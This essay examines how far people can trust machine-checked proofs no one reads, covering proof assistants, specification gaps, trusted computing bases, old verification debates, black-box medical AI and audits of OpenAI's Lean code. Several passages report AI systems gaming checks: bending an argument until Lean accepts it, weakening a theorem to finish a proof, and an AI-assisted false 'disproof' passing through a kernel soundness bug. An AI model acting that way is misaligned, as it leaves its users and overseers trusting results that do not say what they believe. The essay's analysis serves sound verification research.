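# Relying on machine-verified results that no person can check: failures and safeguards in cryptography and medicine

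## What a machine-verified result guarantees, and what it leaves to trust

A machine-verified result is a theorem, or a claim about a computer program, for which a computer has checked every step of the proof. Mathematicians use these checks for proofs too long for referees to check. Engineers use them for code in which a single mistake could do serious harm, such as encryption libraries and parts of the software in medical equipment. Often nobody has read the proof, and people act on the result because they trust the check, so it matters what the check covers.

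The computer checks a formal proof, which states every step in a logical language. In ordinary papers, mathematicians leave out most steps and trust a trained reader to supply them. People write and check formal proofs in software called a proof assistant. The earliest, Automath, dates from 1967. Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, dates the launch of Isabelle to 1986 and the first version of Coq, now called Rocq, to 1989. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013. It is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, and its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can cite.

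Each of these systems has a kernel, the small part that accepts or rejects a finished proof. The claim being proved must also be stated formally. For a program, that statement is the specification, which describes what the program is supposed to do in terms exact enough to prove.

### Why checking is easier than finding

Anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 83 times 97 is 8,051, but finding those two factors from 8,051 alone takes a lot of trial and error. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. Finding one may take years of work or a very large AI model, while checking it only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. HOL Light, a proof assistant with an especially simple design, has ten such rules and three mathematical axioms, and its kernel is a few hundred lines of code.

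In Lean, a person or an AI system writes short commands that search for the steps of a proof. Lean expands these commands into one long expression, the proof term, and a small program called the kernel checks it against the statement. A faulty command may produce a faulty proof term, but the kernel would reject it, as LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains. In their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare the proof term to a certificate in cryptography, because whoever produced it may be unreliable so long as the program that checks it is sound.

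Their notes include a cipher for a single bit. The message and the key are each 0 or 1, and the cipher outputs 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The theorem is that encrypting twice with the same key returns the message. Lean proves it by checking all four combinations of message and key by calculation. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on. If the author left a gap in the proof, it appears in that list as an extra axiom.

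### How proofs outgrew their readers

Johannes Kepler asserted in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more tightly than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of this claim, known as the Kepler conjecture, in 1998. The proof relied heavily on computer calculations. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that twelve referees worked on it for years until they became exhausted and quit. The full proof was published nearly eight years after submission, without complete certification.

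Hales responded with a project to produce a formal proof. It took about 20 work-years, ended in 2014 and produced about 500,000 lines of proof scripts. Checking the scripts takes far less effort than writing them did. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours. Two of the three supporting calculations take less than a day each, and the third takes about 5,000 hours of processor time in the cloud.

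Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they corrected hundreds of small errors while producing the formal proof, and that the most significant error was in the most technically demanding part of the text. They also reworked the argument so thoroughly that the computers checked a new proof of the same theorem, and they do not describe the 1998 proof as verified.

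The team did part of the 20-work-year project in Isabelle and the rest in HOL Light, and no working tool could transfer the Isabelle result to HOL Light. Someone therefore translated its statement by hand, and the HOL Light proof used the translation as an unproved assumption. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

For some years afterwards, people still did this work by hand. The mathematician Peter Scholze proposed the Liquid Tensor Experiment in December 2020 to find out whether a proof was correct, and a large group of contributors completed it in July 2022 (Lee 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*). Then AI systems took over much of the labour. In autoformalisation, AI translates ordinary mathematical text into formal statements and proofs, which Hales says became practical in 2026. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof of the prime number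 theorem, though people had to step in whenever its AI got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks. In March Math Inc. formalised the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions in about 500,000 lines, later pruned to 200,000. By September Anthropic's system had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines in 11 days.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, all experienced formalisers, accept in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems. But they warn that a rush to formalise everything, if done badly, is more likely than not to cause lasting damage.

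Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) caution in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument to produce something Lean accepts. If it succeeds, the formal theorem is proved, but the written proof may still contain a mistake. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to use the theorem, as long as the formal theorem is the right one.

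### A sorting program that loses the list

Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. An engineer writes the specification "for every input, the output is a sorted list", and an AI system delivers a program with a formal proof that the kernel accepts. The program returns an empty list for every input, which meets the specification because an empty list counts as sorted.

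A program that returns an empty list for every input can be correctly proved to always return a sorted list. A list is sorted if no element is larger than the one after it, and an empty list has no elements that could break this rule. Given 3, 1, 2, the program returns an empty list and still meets its specification.

A condition on length would not be enough. LambdaClass mentions a sort proved only to return a list of the same length, which is also true of a program that returns its input unchanged. Even if the specification requires both the right length and sorted order, a program could return 0, 0, 0 for the input 3, 1, 2. The specification should instead require the output to be sorted and to be a permutation of the input, with the same elements, each occurring as often as before, in some order. *Sort*, a chapter from the *Software Foundations* textbooks, defines a correct sorting algorithm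 by exactly these two conditions. For plain numbers, they allow only one output for each input. For example, the list 3, 1, 2 has six permutations, and only 1, 2, 3 is sorted.

The repaired specification still sets no limit on time or memory. If the numbers are patients' urgency scores, the hospital may want patients with equal scores to stay in order of arrival, but the specification doesn't require that either. The theorem about the one-bit cipher has a worse omission, because it doesn't require secrecy. A "cipher" that returns every message unchanged also satisfies the theorem, since applying it twice gives back the message.

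A specification gap is a difference between what was formally proved and what users need or believe was proved. It can come from a definition as well as from a missing condition. Freer and Subramanian point out that Mathlib's derivative function returns 0 wherever no derivative exists, so a formula may appear to hold without the conditions a textbook would attach.

A proof cannot establish that a formal definition captures the informal idea behind it, according to *Sort*, which quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." Its partial remedy is to define the same idea in two ways and prove that the definitions agree. For example, it defines "sorted" by comparing neighbours and again by comparing any two positions. This check would expose a mistake in either definition, but it would not have caught the program above, because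 an empty list is sorted under both.

### One claim from intention to use

A real example has more layers. An AI agent recently converted zlib, a widely used data compression library, from C into Lean. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) gives the main theorem, which is that compressing data at any level and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data is smaller than one gibibyte (1,073,741,824 bytes). A user would put this more loosely as "this software never damages my files". The table follows that claim through its layers, ending with an invented hospital.

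| Layer | In the zlib example | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intended meaning | Compression never damages a file | That this is all the user needs |
| Formal statement | The round trip returns the same bytes, below the size limit | That the definitions and the limit fit the intention |
| Proof | A proof term from an AI agent | Only the axioms |
| Checker | Lean's kernel | That the logic is consistent and the kernel has no relevant fault |
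| Compiled program | Machine code, produced from Lean by way of C | The compilers and their supporting code |
| Hardware | The processor and memory of one computer | That they behave as the compilers assume |
| Use | A hospital archives its scans | That staff run the verified version and respect the limit |

The AI agent chose a size limit that was sufficient to finish its proof. Compression does not require the limit, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it. Until someone does, the theorem does not cover larger scans. The theorem also applies only to the new Lean program, and the C library that many systems run today has no such proof. A round trip also does not show that other software can read the compressed files. The evidence for that is that the Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.

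The trusted computing base is everything that a proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the verified claim to hold. The developers of seL4, the verified core of an operating system, describe theirs in *What the Proofs Assume*, which lists about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proofs also assume that the hardware works within its operating conditions and that devices that write directly to memory are absent or well behaved. On some processors, an automatic tool verifies the compiled machine code, so the compiler need not be trusted. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the developers' model of the hardware and does not cover leaks through timing.

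The same developers also assume that their proof assistant checked the proof correctly, but they consider their other assumptions much more likely to cause trouble and advise anyone who is worried to focus on those. Even a verified checker requires some trust. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* describes proof checkers verified down to machine code, which still depend on the definitions of the problem, a model of the machine and the proof assistant used to verify them.

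Authors can enlarge the trusted computing base without changing the theorem. Some Lean proofs run a long calculation as compiled code and accept its answer without checking it in the kernel, which Freer and Subramanian say can be 10,000 times faster than running the calculation there. Such a proof also depends on Lean's compiler, and external checkers cannot recheck it, according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference.

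Device engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it serves its purpose in use. Michelle Glembin, an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), described the distinction in similar terms at a 2026 conference, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The FDA's 2002 guidance on software, as quoted by Medical Device Network, defines software validation partly as confirming that "software specifications conform to user needs and intended uses". The sorting program that returns an empty list would pass verification but fail validation, because a nurse could not use the list.

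Under the FDA guidance, a manufacturer that uses someone else's software must work out what more is needed to show that the software suits its own device. This applies even when the software is a proved component.

### Adding up the layers

A simple calculation shows how the layers combine. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that the formal statement misses the intended meaning with probability 2%, that the checker wrongly accepts the proof with probability 0.1%, that the compiled program or the hardware misbehaves with probability 0.5%, and that people use the system outside its proper conditions with probability 3%. The claim fails its users only if at least one of these things happens. The probability of at least one event among several is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule that mathematicians call the union bound:

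P(failure) ≤ 2% + 0.1% + 0.5% + 3% = 5.6%

The rule holds even if the failures are connected, which is useful because a hurried organisation may well both misstate a requirement and misuse the product. If the failures were independent, the exact chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.98 × 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.97), or about 5.5%. The bound requires a complete list of layers, because the sum omits the risk from any layer that nobody thought of.

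The checker is the smallest term in the bound. A perfect checker would lower the bound only from 5.6% to 5.5%, while halving the risk of a wrong statement would lower it to 4.6%, and halving the risk of misuse to 4.1%. The seL4 developers' advice is consistent with this, but they were considering proofs that people wrote in good faith. The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, because an AI system under pressure to get a proof accepted may find a fault that no honest author would encounter. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how an AI-assisted "disproof" of a famous conjecture got past Lean's kernel in July 2026 through a soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. The developers fixed the bug within days. The 0.1% estimate for the checker may be too low for AI-generated proofs.

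### Unreadable proofs, unreadable statements and no proof at all

A user can do more to reduce the risk of a wrong statement if someone can read it. The Kepler conjecture has a clear statement, although its formal proof is unreadable. For a packing of balls of radius 1, the formal theorem says that the number of centres inside a large sphere of radius r is at most πr³/√18 + cr², where c is a constant that may depend on the packing. Dividing the number of centres by r³ gives the share of the sphere that the balls fill, ignoring small discrepancies at the edge. That share is therefore at most π/√18 + c/r. As r grows, c/r approaches zero, so the bound approaches π/√18, or about 74%, as in the original conjecture. A mathematician can check this reasoning in minutes and rely on the computer to check the half-million lines of proof.

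Sometimes the statement itself is too long to read with confidence. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, now has a formal proof, but about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its formal statement means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that its author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of those definitions carefully. The kernel's acceptance of the proof leaves open the most important question, whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

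Machine-verified claims in cryptography vary in how easily a person can judge what they say. The claim that a fast multiplication routine always gives the same answer as the schoolbook method is short, even if its proof is long. A claim that a protocol is secure has to define the attacker, the attacker's powers and what counts as a successful attack, and those definitions may be as hard to judge as a proof.

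Medicine often has no proof to check. Nobody can write a formal statement of what a tumour looks like in a scan, so nobody can prove that a program finds tumours. The evidence comes from tests and clinical trials, and it applies, with a margin of error, to patients and equipment like those in the trial. Other medical software does allow proof. An engineer might prove that an infusion pump never exceeds a set dose rate, but a person still has to choose the rate. As de Moura observes, a specification for a medical device encodes values as well as logic, and someone has to decide what "correct" means.

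## Arguments from principle: can a result be relied on if nobody understands it?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), he found it with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, which no human has read through. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a day later the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation behind Lean declared their "full confidence" in the proof. McBurnett quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

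The theorem is still proved. An older dispute, which began over computer programs, is about whether people may rely on such a result and what they give up if they do.

### Proof as a social process

In the 1970s some computer scientists hoped that programmers would one day prove their programs correct, as mathematicians prove theorems. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that this hope was based on a mistaken view of mathematics. In their view, publishing a proof settles very little. They cited an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which other mathematicians ignore, and noted that Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

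Confidence in a proof comes later, from what other mathematicians do with it. The author explains it to colleagues, and reconsiders if they are unconvinced. Referees and then readers go through it. People who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs, and they grow more confident if no contradiction turns up. A formal verification of a program cannot be checked this way because it is too long and dull for anyone to read, so people must believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith", or not believe it at all.

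De Millo and colleagues then imagine a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and comes back hours later to find a 20,000-line verification and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer still doesn't know within what limits the program will work, or what it will do beyond them. Believing the message may make the system more dangerous, because designers who feel certain tend to remove safeguards. De Millo and colleagues call this the Titanic effect and give the example of Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling errors while a program runs, because they expected people to verify every Euclid program.

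In practice, they predicted, the message for a real program would never read "VERIFIED". The seL4 proofs have since refuted that. They were right that hardly anyone would read such verifications, but it does not follow that nobody can check them, because a computer can do the mechanical part of the checking. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, already suggested that automated checking might help to weed out faulty proofs. Human reading is also too weak a filter to support their argument. The flaw in Kempe's proof went unnoticed for eleven years, and the referees of the Kepler proof gave up. Mathematicians also believe many results whose proofs they have not read. *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014) points out that they often have to form a view of a result without access to its proof.

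*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) concludes that the 1979 paper was right to call acceptance a social process but wrong about where that process would lead. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who responded to the paper at the time in a *Letter to the Editor*, later said it made excellent observations. He objected that it contrasted a sensible engineering approach without verification with a view of verification that only the most naive advocates held, though he admitted that there were quite a few of them.

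One part of their argument is still convincing. When mathematicians restate and reuse a theorem, they also test whether it was worth stating in that form, which a kernel does not do. De Millo and colleagues mention Euler's formula for solids, which mathematicians reformulated for almost two hundred years before they settled on its form.

### A theorem about a model and a machine in a room

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that the 1979 paper's conclusion was right but the reason given for it was wrong. He disputed the computer scientist Tony Hoare's claim that every consequence of running a program can in principle "be found out from the text of the program itself" by deduction (reproduced in Rapaport's *Can Programs Be Verified?*, 2012).

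Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argues that this view confuses algorithms with programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, and people can prove theorems about it. A program loaded into a computer causes physical events, and its behaviour can be known only "with the uncertainty that attends empirical knowledge", a phrase of Fetzer's that Barwise quotes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* similarly notes that the abstract machines programmers reason with never overheat or explode. Fetzer concludes that verification cannot, even in theory, be a generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee how a program performs.

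Ten verification researchers, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989), protested in *Editorial Process Verification* that their field had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. In another letter, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young compared verification to physical science. As Barwise summarises it, they conceded that a physical logic gate does not always behave like the mathematical function that describes it. But they considered the gap small enough to ignore, and thought that anyone who refused to reason from such models would have to reject physics too. Fetzer replied that he was attacking what advocates of verification had claimed, openly or by implication. Hoare's sentence partly supports him. Yet in another passage that Rapaport reproduces, Hoare described confidence in a fully verified system as "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", which already admits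 the physical gap.

Barwise treats program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. A theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits, and nobody can prove the fit. He thinks that models of computers fit rather well, because people build computers and know how they work, but that models of the surroundings and the users fit much worse. He considers a user's beliefs, desires and skill with a mouse far harder to model than the computer. He also observes that many faults in released programs come from situations the designers failed to anticipate, rather than from programming errors.

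Fetzer's argument therefore counts only against someone who would stop testing, which is how Paulson (2025) reads it in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Paulson, who helped to create Isabelle, asked Gerwin Klein what his team still tests in seL4. Klein's list includes code that the proofs assume is correct, configurations the proofs don't cover, performance and timing, and whether the programming interface is the one the team intended. The argument explains why those tests are necessary, but it cannot be used to estimate how often hardware fails or how badly a model fits, which a hospital would need to know to choose between a verified pump and an unverified one.

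### Specification, regress and utility

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, 162 of them with Lean proofs. DeMillo and Lipton, two of the 1979 authors, responded in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They call the release industrial pollution and raise three objections to relying on such proofs, which they name specification, regress and utility.

Euler's formula illustrates the specification objection. It states that a solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler had in mind solids without holes or cavities, but the concepts needed to exclude the others did not exist in 1750. An AI system that translates a conjecture into formal definitions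 can create the same kind of specification gap by getting a boundary condition slightly wrong.

This objection is serious. It means that someone has to read the definitions, but it gives no reason to read the millions of lines that follow them.

The regress objection is that a proof checker also needs checking, because it is a program with its own trusted computing base. DeMillo and Lipton recall a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that inspecting a program's text is not enough to establish that it can be trusted, since the tools that compile and run it may be corrupt. They also cite a post about a run of soundness bugs in Lean in the summer of 2026. Hales wrote the post, but they attribute it to the mathematician Terence Tao. They fear that one false theorem in a shared library would allow people to prove anything, since any statement follows from a contradiction,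 and they call this danger the "Single Point of Collapse".

Their list of things to trust is too long, however, because it includes the reasoning of the AI model that wrote the proof. The kernel checks the proof term whatever its origin, so nobody has to trust that reasoning. The fear about libraries also needs qualifying, since a false theorem damages only the proofs that use it, directly or through other theorems. If the fault is in the checker, the developers can repair it and recheck every proof, and any proof that depended on the fault should then fail. Mathematicians who discover a mistake in an old printed paper have to trace its consequences by hand.

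The utility objection is about missing understanding, and it applies even if the theorem is true. DeMillo and Lipton ask, "So what?", even if the definitions are right, the kernel is sound and the proof contains no error. They argue that if nobody can read the proof, people learn only whether it was verified, and not the ideas that a student could use on another problem. They report that OpenAI withdrew or revised several papers because of errors, but they don't identify any of those papers as Lean-checked, and they name no checked theorem from the release that turned out to be false.

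De Toffoli and Duede make the complaint in more philosophical terms in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Traditionally, one expert could understand the ideas in a proof and pass them to another. Mathematicians value proofs because they give reasons to believe a result without taking anyone's word for it. In practice, mathematicians trust colleagues for results outside their own speciality, but in principle they could check the proofs themselves. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that formal proofs provide certainty more directly, but they doubt that certainty is all mathematicians want. Their title is harsher than this argument, which gives no reason to think the Riemann hypothesis is false.

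Avigad agrees in *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) that mathematics aims at understanding as well as true statements. In a reply published in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that if truth has value apart from our ability to understand it, people should welcome a machine that finds useful truths. In another, Levent Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become excellent at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. *The Siren Call* answers Doğan that it does not assume this and asks only that results not be accepted until they are explained.

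How reasonable it is to wait for an explanation depends on the result. Number theorists lose little if they spend ten years finding out why the Riemann hypothesis is true. But if a machine-checked argument shows how to break a cipher that banks use, customers may lose money every month that the banks wait to act.

### How to believe a proof without reading it

Pollack (1997) makes the most careful case for reliance in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*. He asks how someone who receives computer files that supposedly prove Fermat's Last Theorem could come to believe the theorem. Anthropic's 13 million lines have since made this a practical question. Pollack agrees with De Millo and colleagues that people come to believe proofs through the social mechanisms of mathematics, but he completely disagrees that machine-checked proofs are excluded from those mechanisms.

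He argues that a machine can settle whether the files contain a valid formal proof, but only a person can settle whether the proof's last line is a correct statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Pollack recommends checking the proof with a small program that does nothing except confirm steps. The reader can study this program instead of the enormous proof, and other people can study it too, or write their own checker and run the proof through that. To understand what was proved, the reader needs the final statement, any unproved assumptions, and every definition on which the statement directly or indirectly depends, but not the lemmas in between. Pollack adds that a person reads a formula as text on a screen while the checker works on an internal version of it, so the software that converts one into the other must also be simple enough to trust.

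All this helps only if the checker is easier to understand than the proofs. Pollack repeats a remark by J Moore, one of the creators of the early prover NQTHM, that for a long time its code was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a doubter would have done better to read the proofs. HOL Light's kernel, by contrast, is short enough for people to check by hand, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*. De Moura's Lean also has a small kernel, and separately written checkers can recheck its proofs. Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. He defines a formal proof by how exhaustively it is checked, and his definition does not require that a person can follow the argument. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) observes that people who trust their proof-checking software happily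 let language models write the proofs, and he gives the example of HOL Light, which "has survived particularly intense audits".

Pollack says that this only partly answers the question of who checks the checker. The small program depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor. Engineers could verify those too, but the verification would be another huge proof, which would need a checker. The program ultimately runs on a physical device, and belief in that device's behaviour rests on experiment. Pollack had hoped to show that believing a machine-checked proof raises no philosophical problems beyond those of believing an ordinary one, and he concedes that he failed. He also finds it odd to hold machines to this standard when nobody asks for a certificate of the eyesight and short-term memory that a human reader relies on.

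*Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) describes the fear behind the regress as dependence on "unverifiable verifiers", checkers too large or opaque for people to audit. According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), the regress either continues or stops when a person judges, unaided, that a formal object has a particular informal meaning. Small kernels still require that judgement, but they reduce what people must judge from millions of lines to a statement, its definitions and a short program, which for practical purposes is most of what anyone could want.

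A second checker reduces the risk further, and how much depends on how different it is from the first. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two checkers would wrongly accept a particular false proof with probability 1 in 1,000. If their faults are unrelated, both will accept it with probability 1 in 1,000,000. If the second checker shares half of the first one's faults, perhaps because its programmers copied the same design, the probability is about 1 in 2,000, half the risk with one checker. DeMillo and Lipton argue that Lean's checkers share blind spots.

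In *Human skepticism and formal verification*, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman (2026) takes a middle position. He believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He follows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes in describing proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who gives in only when forced to. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but a mathematician who questions an argument also comes to understand the subject more clearly, and they do not gain that understanding from a certificate. By his standard, he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

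As a description of what most people do, this seems right. But the authority is unusual because a doubter can repeat its work. McBurnett downloaded and checked all the formal proofs that OpenAI had provided, though he admitted that he did not understand any of them. He no longer had to take OpenAI's word that the proofs passed, but he still had to trust Lean and whoever had read the statements. Formal proofs can also be readable. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that the designers of Mizar, another proof assistant, and of Isabelle's proof language intended people to be able to read the proofs.

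### The same dispute in medicine

Computer users have for some time accepted programs that nobody understands. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) gives the examples of neural networks that beat chess grandmasters or tell cats from dogs, although no one can work out how they do it by looking at the numbers inside them. He invites mathematicians to compare their own situation with this.

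The comparison leaves out whether people can understand the process behind a result, which matters a great deal in medicine. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls a system "algorithmically transparent" if people know and can understand the procedures that govern it. The program behind the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem was transparent in this sense, since it applied to 1,834 graphs the same rules that a mathematician would apply by hand. Deep learning models are not transparent, but a Lean kernel is, so an AI-written proof checked in Lean is an opaque product that a transparent process has checked. No such process checks a neural network's reading of a mammogram, so doctors need another reason to trust it.

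*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues for judging black-box medical systems by their demonstrated accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without a settled account of its action. Medicine's knowledge of causes is often incomplete, and a plausible explanation may be wrong, so London maintains that being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and confirm its accuracy by experiment. But he also argues that regulators should confine a system to the tasks for which someone has tested it.

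*Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) supports this attitude with a theory called computational reliabilism. On this theory, a person may justifiably believe the output of an opaque process if the process reliably produces correct results. Evidence of reliability comes from verification and validation, tests of whether results stay stable when conditions vary, the history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. None of these requires anyone to follow the computation. The paper also separates belief from action. A doctor may be justified in believing a system's prediction and still have to deliberate about what to do for the patient, because the prediction doesn't show what the patient wants.

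Rudin (2019) disagrees in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. People can follow an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, directly. An opaque model needs a second program to explain it, and she argues that this explanation cannot be entirely faithful. If it matched the original model everywhere, it would be the original model, and nobody would need the opaque version. She also denies that interpretability usually requires giving up accuracy, at least where the data consist of meaningful measurements. In her best-known example, from criminal justice, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that may draw on more than 130 factors.

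Rudin and London disagree less than they seem to, because London has no reason to prefer an opaque model when an interpretable one is equally accurate. They conflict when the opaque model is more accurate, as may happen with medical images, where a single pixel means little. The choice then depends on measured accuracy, which arguments from principle can't establish.

### Understanding as an end and as a safeguard

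De Toffoli and Duede value understanding for its own sake, and so do DeMillo and Lipton when they press the utility objection. Better proof checkers would not satisfy them, and should not, because a checker does not produce understanding. But their argument has little bearing on whether an encryption library is safe to install, since the people who use the library never understood its mathematics.

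Others value understanding because it catches errors. Lipton (2013) writes in *surely you are joking* that explaining a proof to other people is one of the best ways to be sure you understand it, and that he has often thought he had a proof until he tried to explain it. Rudin gives a medical example in which researchers found that a neural network trained on chest X-rays was relying on the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of X-ray machine. An interpretable model would have made this reliance obvious.

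Those who see understanding as a safeguard should say which errors it catches that other checks would miss. There are now very few such errors in the steps of a formal proof, because a proof checker's kernel is less likely to accept a faulty step than a tired referee is. Human understanding is still the main protection against errors in the statement of the theorem. For a clinical system with no specification, it may be the only way to discover a shortcut, such as reliance on the "portable" label, before the system is used in a hospital with different equipment.

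That hospital's case raises the other point of disagreement, whether a good record carries over to new cases. If a system fails with probability p on each case, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. An unbroken run of 3,000 successes is therefore fair evidence, at the commonly used 95% level, that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. Applying that bound to future cases assumes that they resemble past ones. If 1% of next year's patients come from a scanner that is new to the system, and the system fails on all of them, the overall failure rate could reach about 1.1%, eleven times the bound.

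Software's past performance is an especially poor guide to how it will behave in future. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues described programs as "jagged and full of holes", because changing a single bit may wreck a system. They used this as an argument against verification, since a proof about one version might not transfer to the next. It is at least as good an argument against relying on past performance. Paulson compares testing a computer with test-driving a car that runs beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A proof covers every input that the specification allows, however rare, and engineers can run the checker again after each change. Nobody can do this for a neural network that reads scans, so a hospital that installs a retrained version has to ask how much of the previous version's record still applies.

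Proof checkers also have track records, and computational reliabilism applies to them as much as to clinical systems. But part of the confidence in established kernels comes from decades of use by people who weren't trying to get false proofs accepted. That is weak evidence of how reliable the kernels will be when AI systems search for anything a kernel will accept.

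## Audits of formal statements: was the right thing proved?

People have to compare a machine-verified theorem's formal statement with the announced claim to find out whether the right thing was proved. In 2025 and 2026 they did this for competition problems, research papers and some of the most famous results in mathematics, and they often found mismatches.

On his blog, Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number 3 or greater. The Lean version looks the same: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles because a false statement can be written in Lean, though it can't be proved.

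Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would soon discover this mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is harder to catch. If the author had excluded zero but typed n = 3 instead of n ≥ 3, the statement would be true, and much easier to prove than Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel would accept the proof, and only a reader would notice that the other exponents were missing.

### The Lean code in OpenAI's release

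OpenAI released 722 papers on 6 October 2026, giving auditors a great deal to check. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI described the Lean code as formalisations of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more. It warned in its notes to the files, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

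OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code, and Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign.

DeMillo and Lipton counted 162 papers with Lean proofs in October. By mid-November, Xena estimated that around 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, had some Lean code, perhaps because OpenAI had added more. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which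 Buzzard considers an impressive achievement but is not the conjecture. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis also does not state that paper's main theorem.

OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete. Other people's summaries of the release can easily omit that the coverage is partial. *OpenAI Math Collection* puts a "Lean" badge on each group of papers that has a formalisation, but a reader cannot tell from the badge which theorem the code proves. The evidence for those 38 or so main theorems is the written proof, as it is for a paper with no Lean code. Buzzard adds that nobody has yet systematically compared the statements for many of the other papers, although he has no reason to expect failures.

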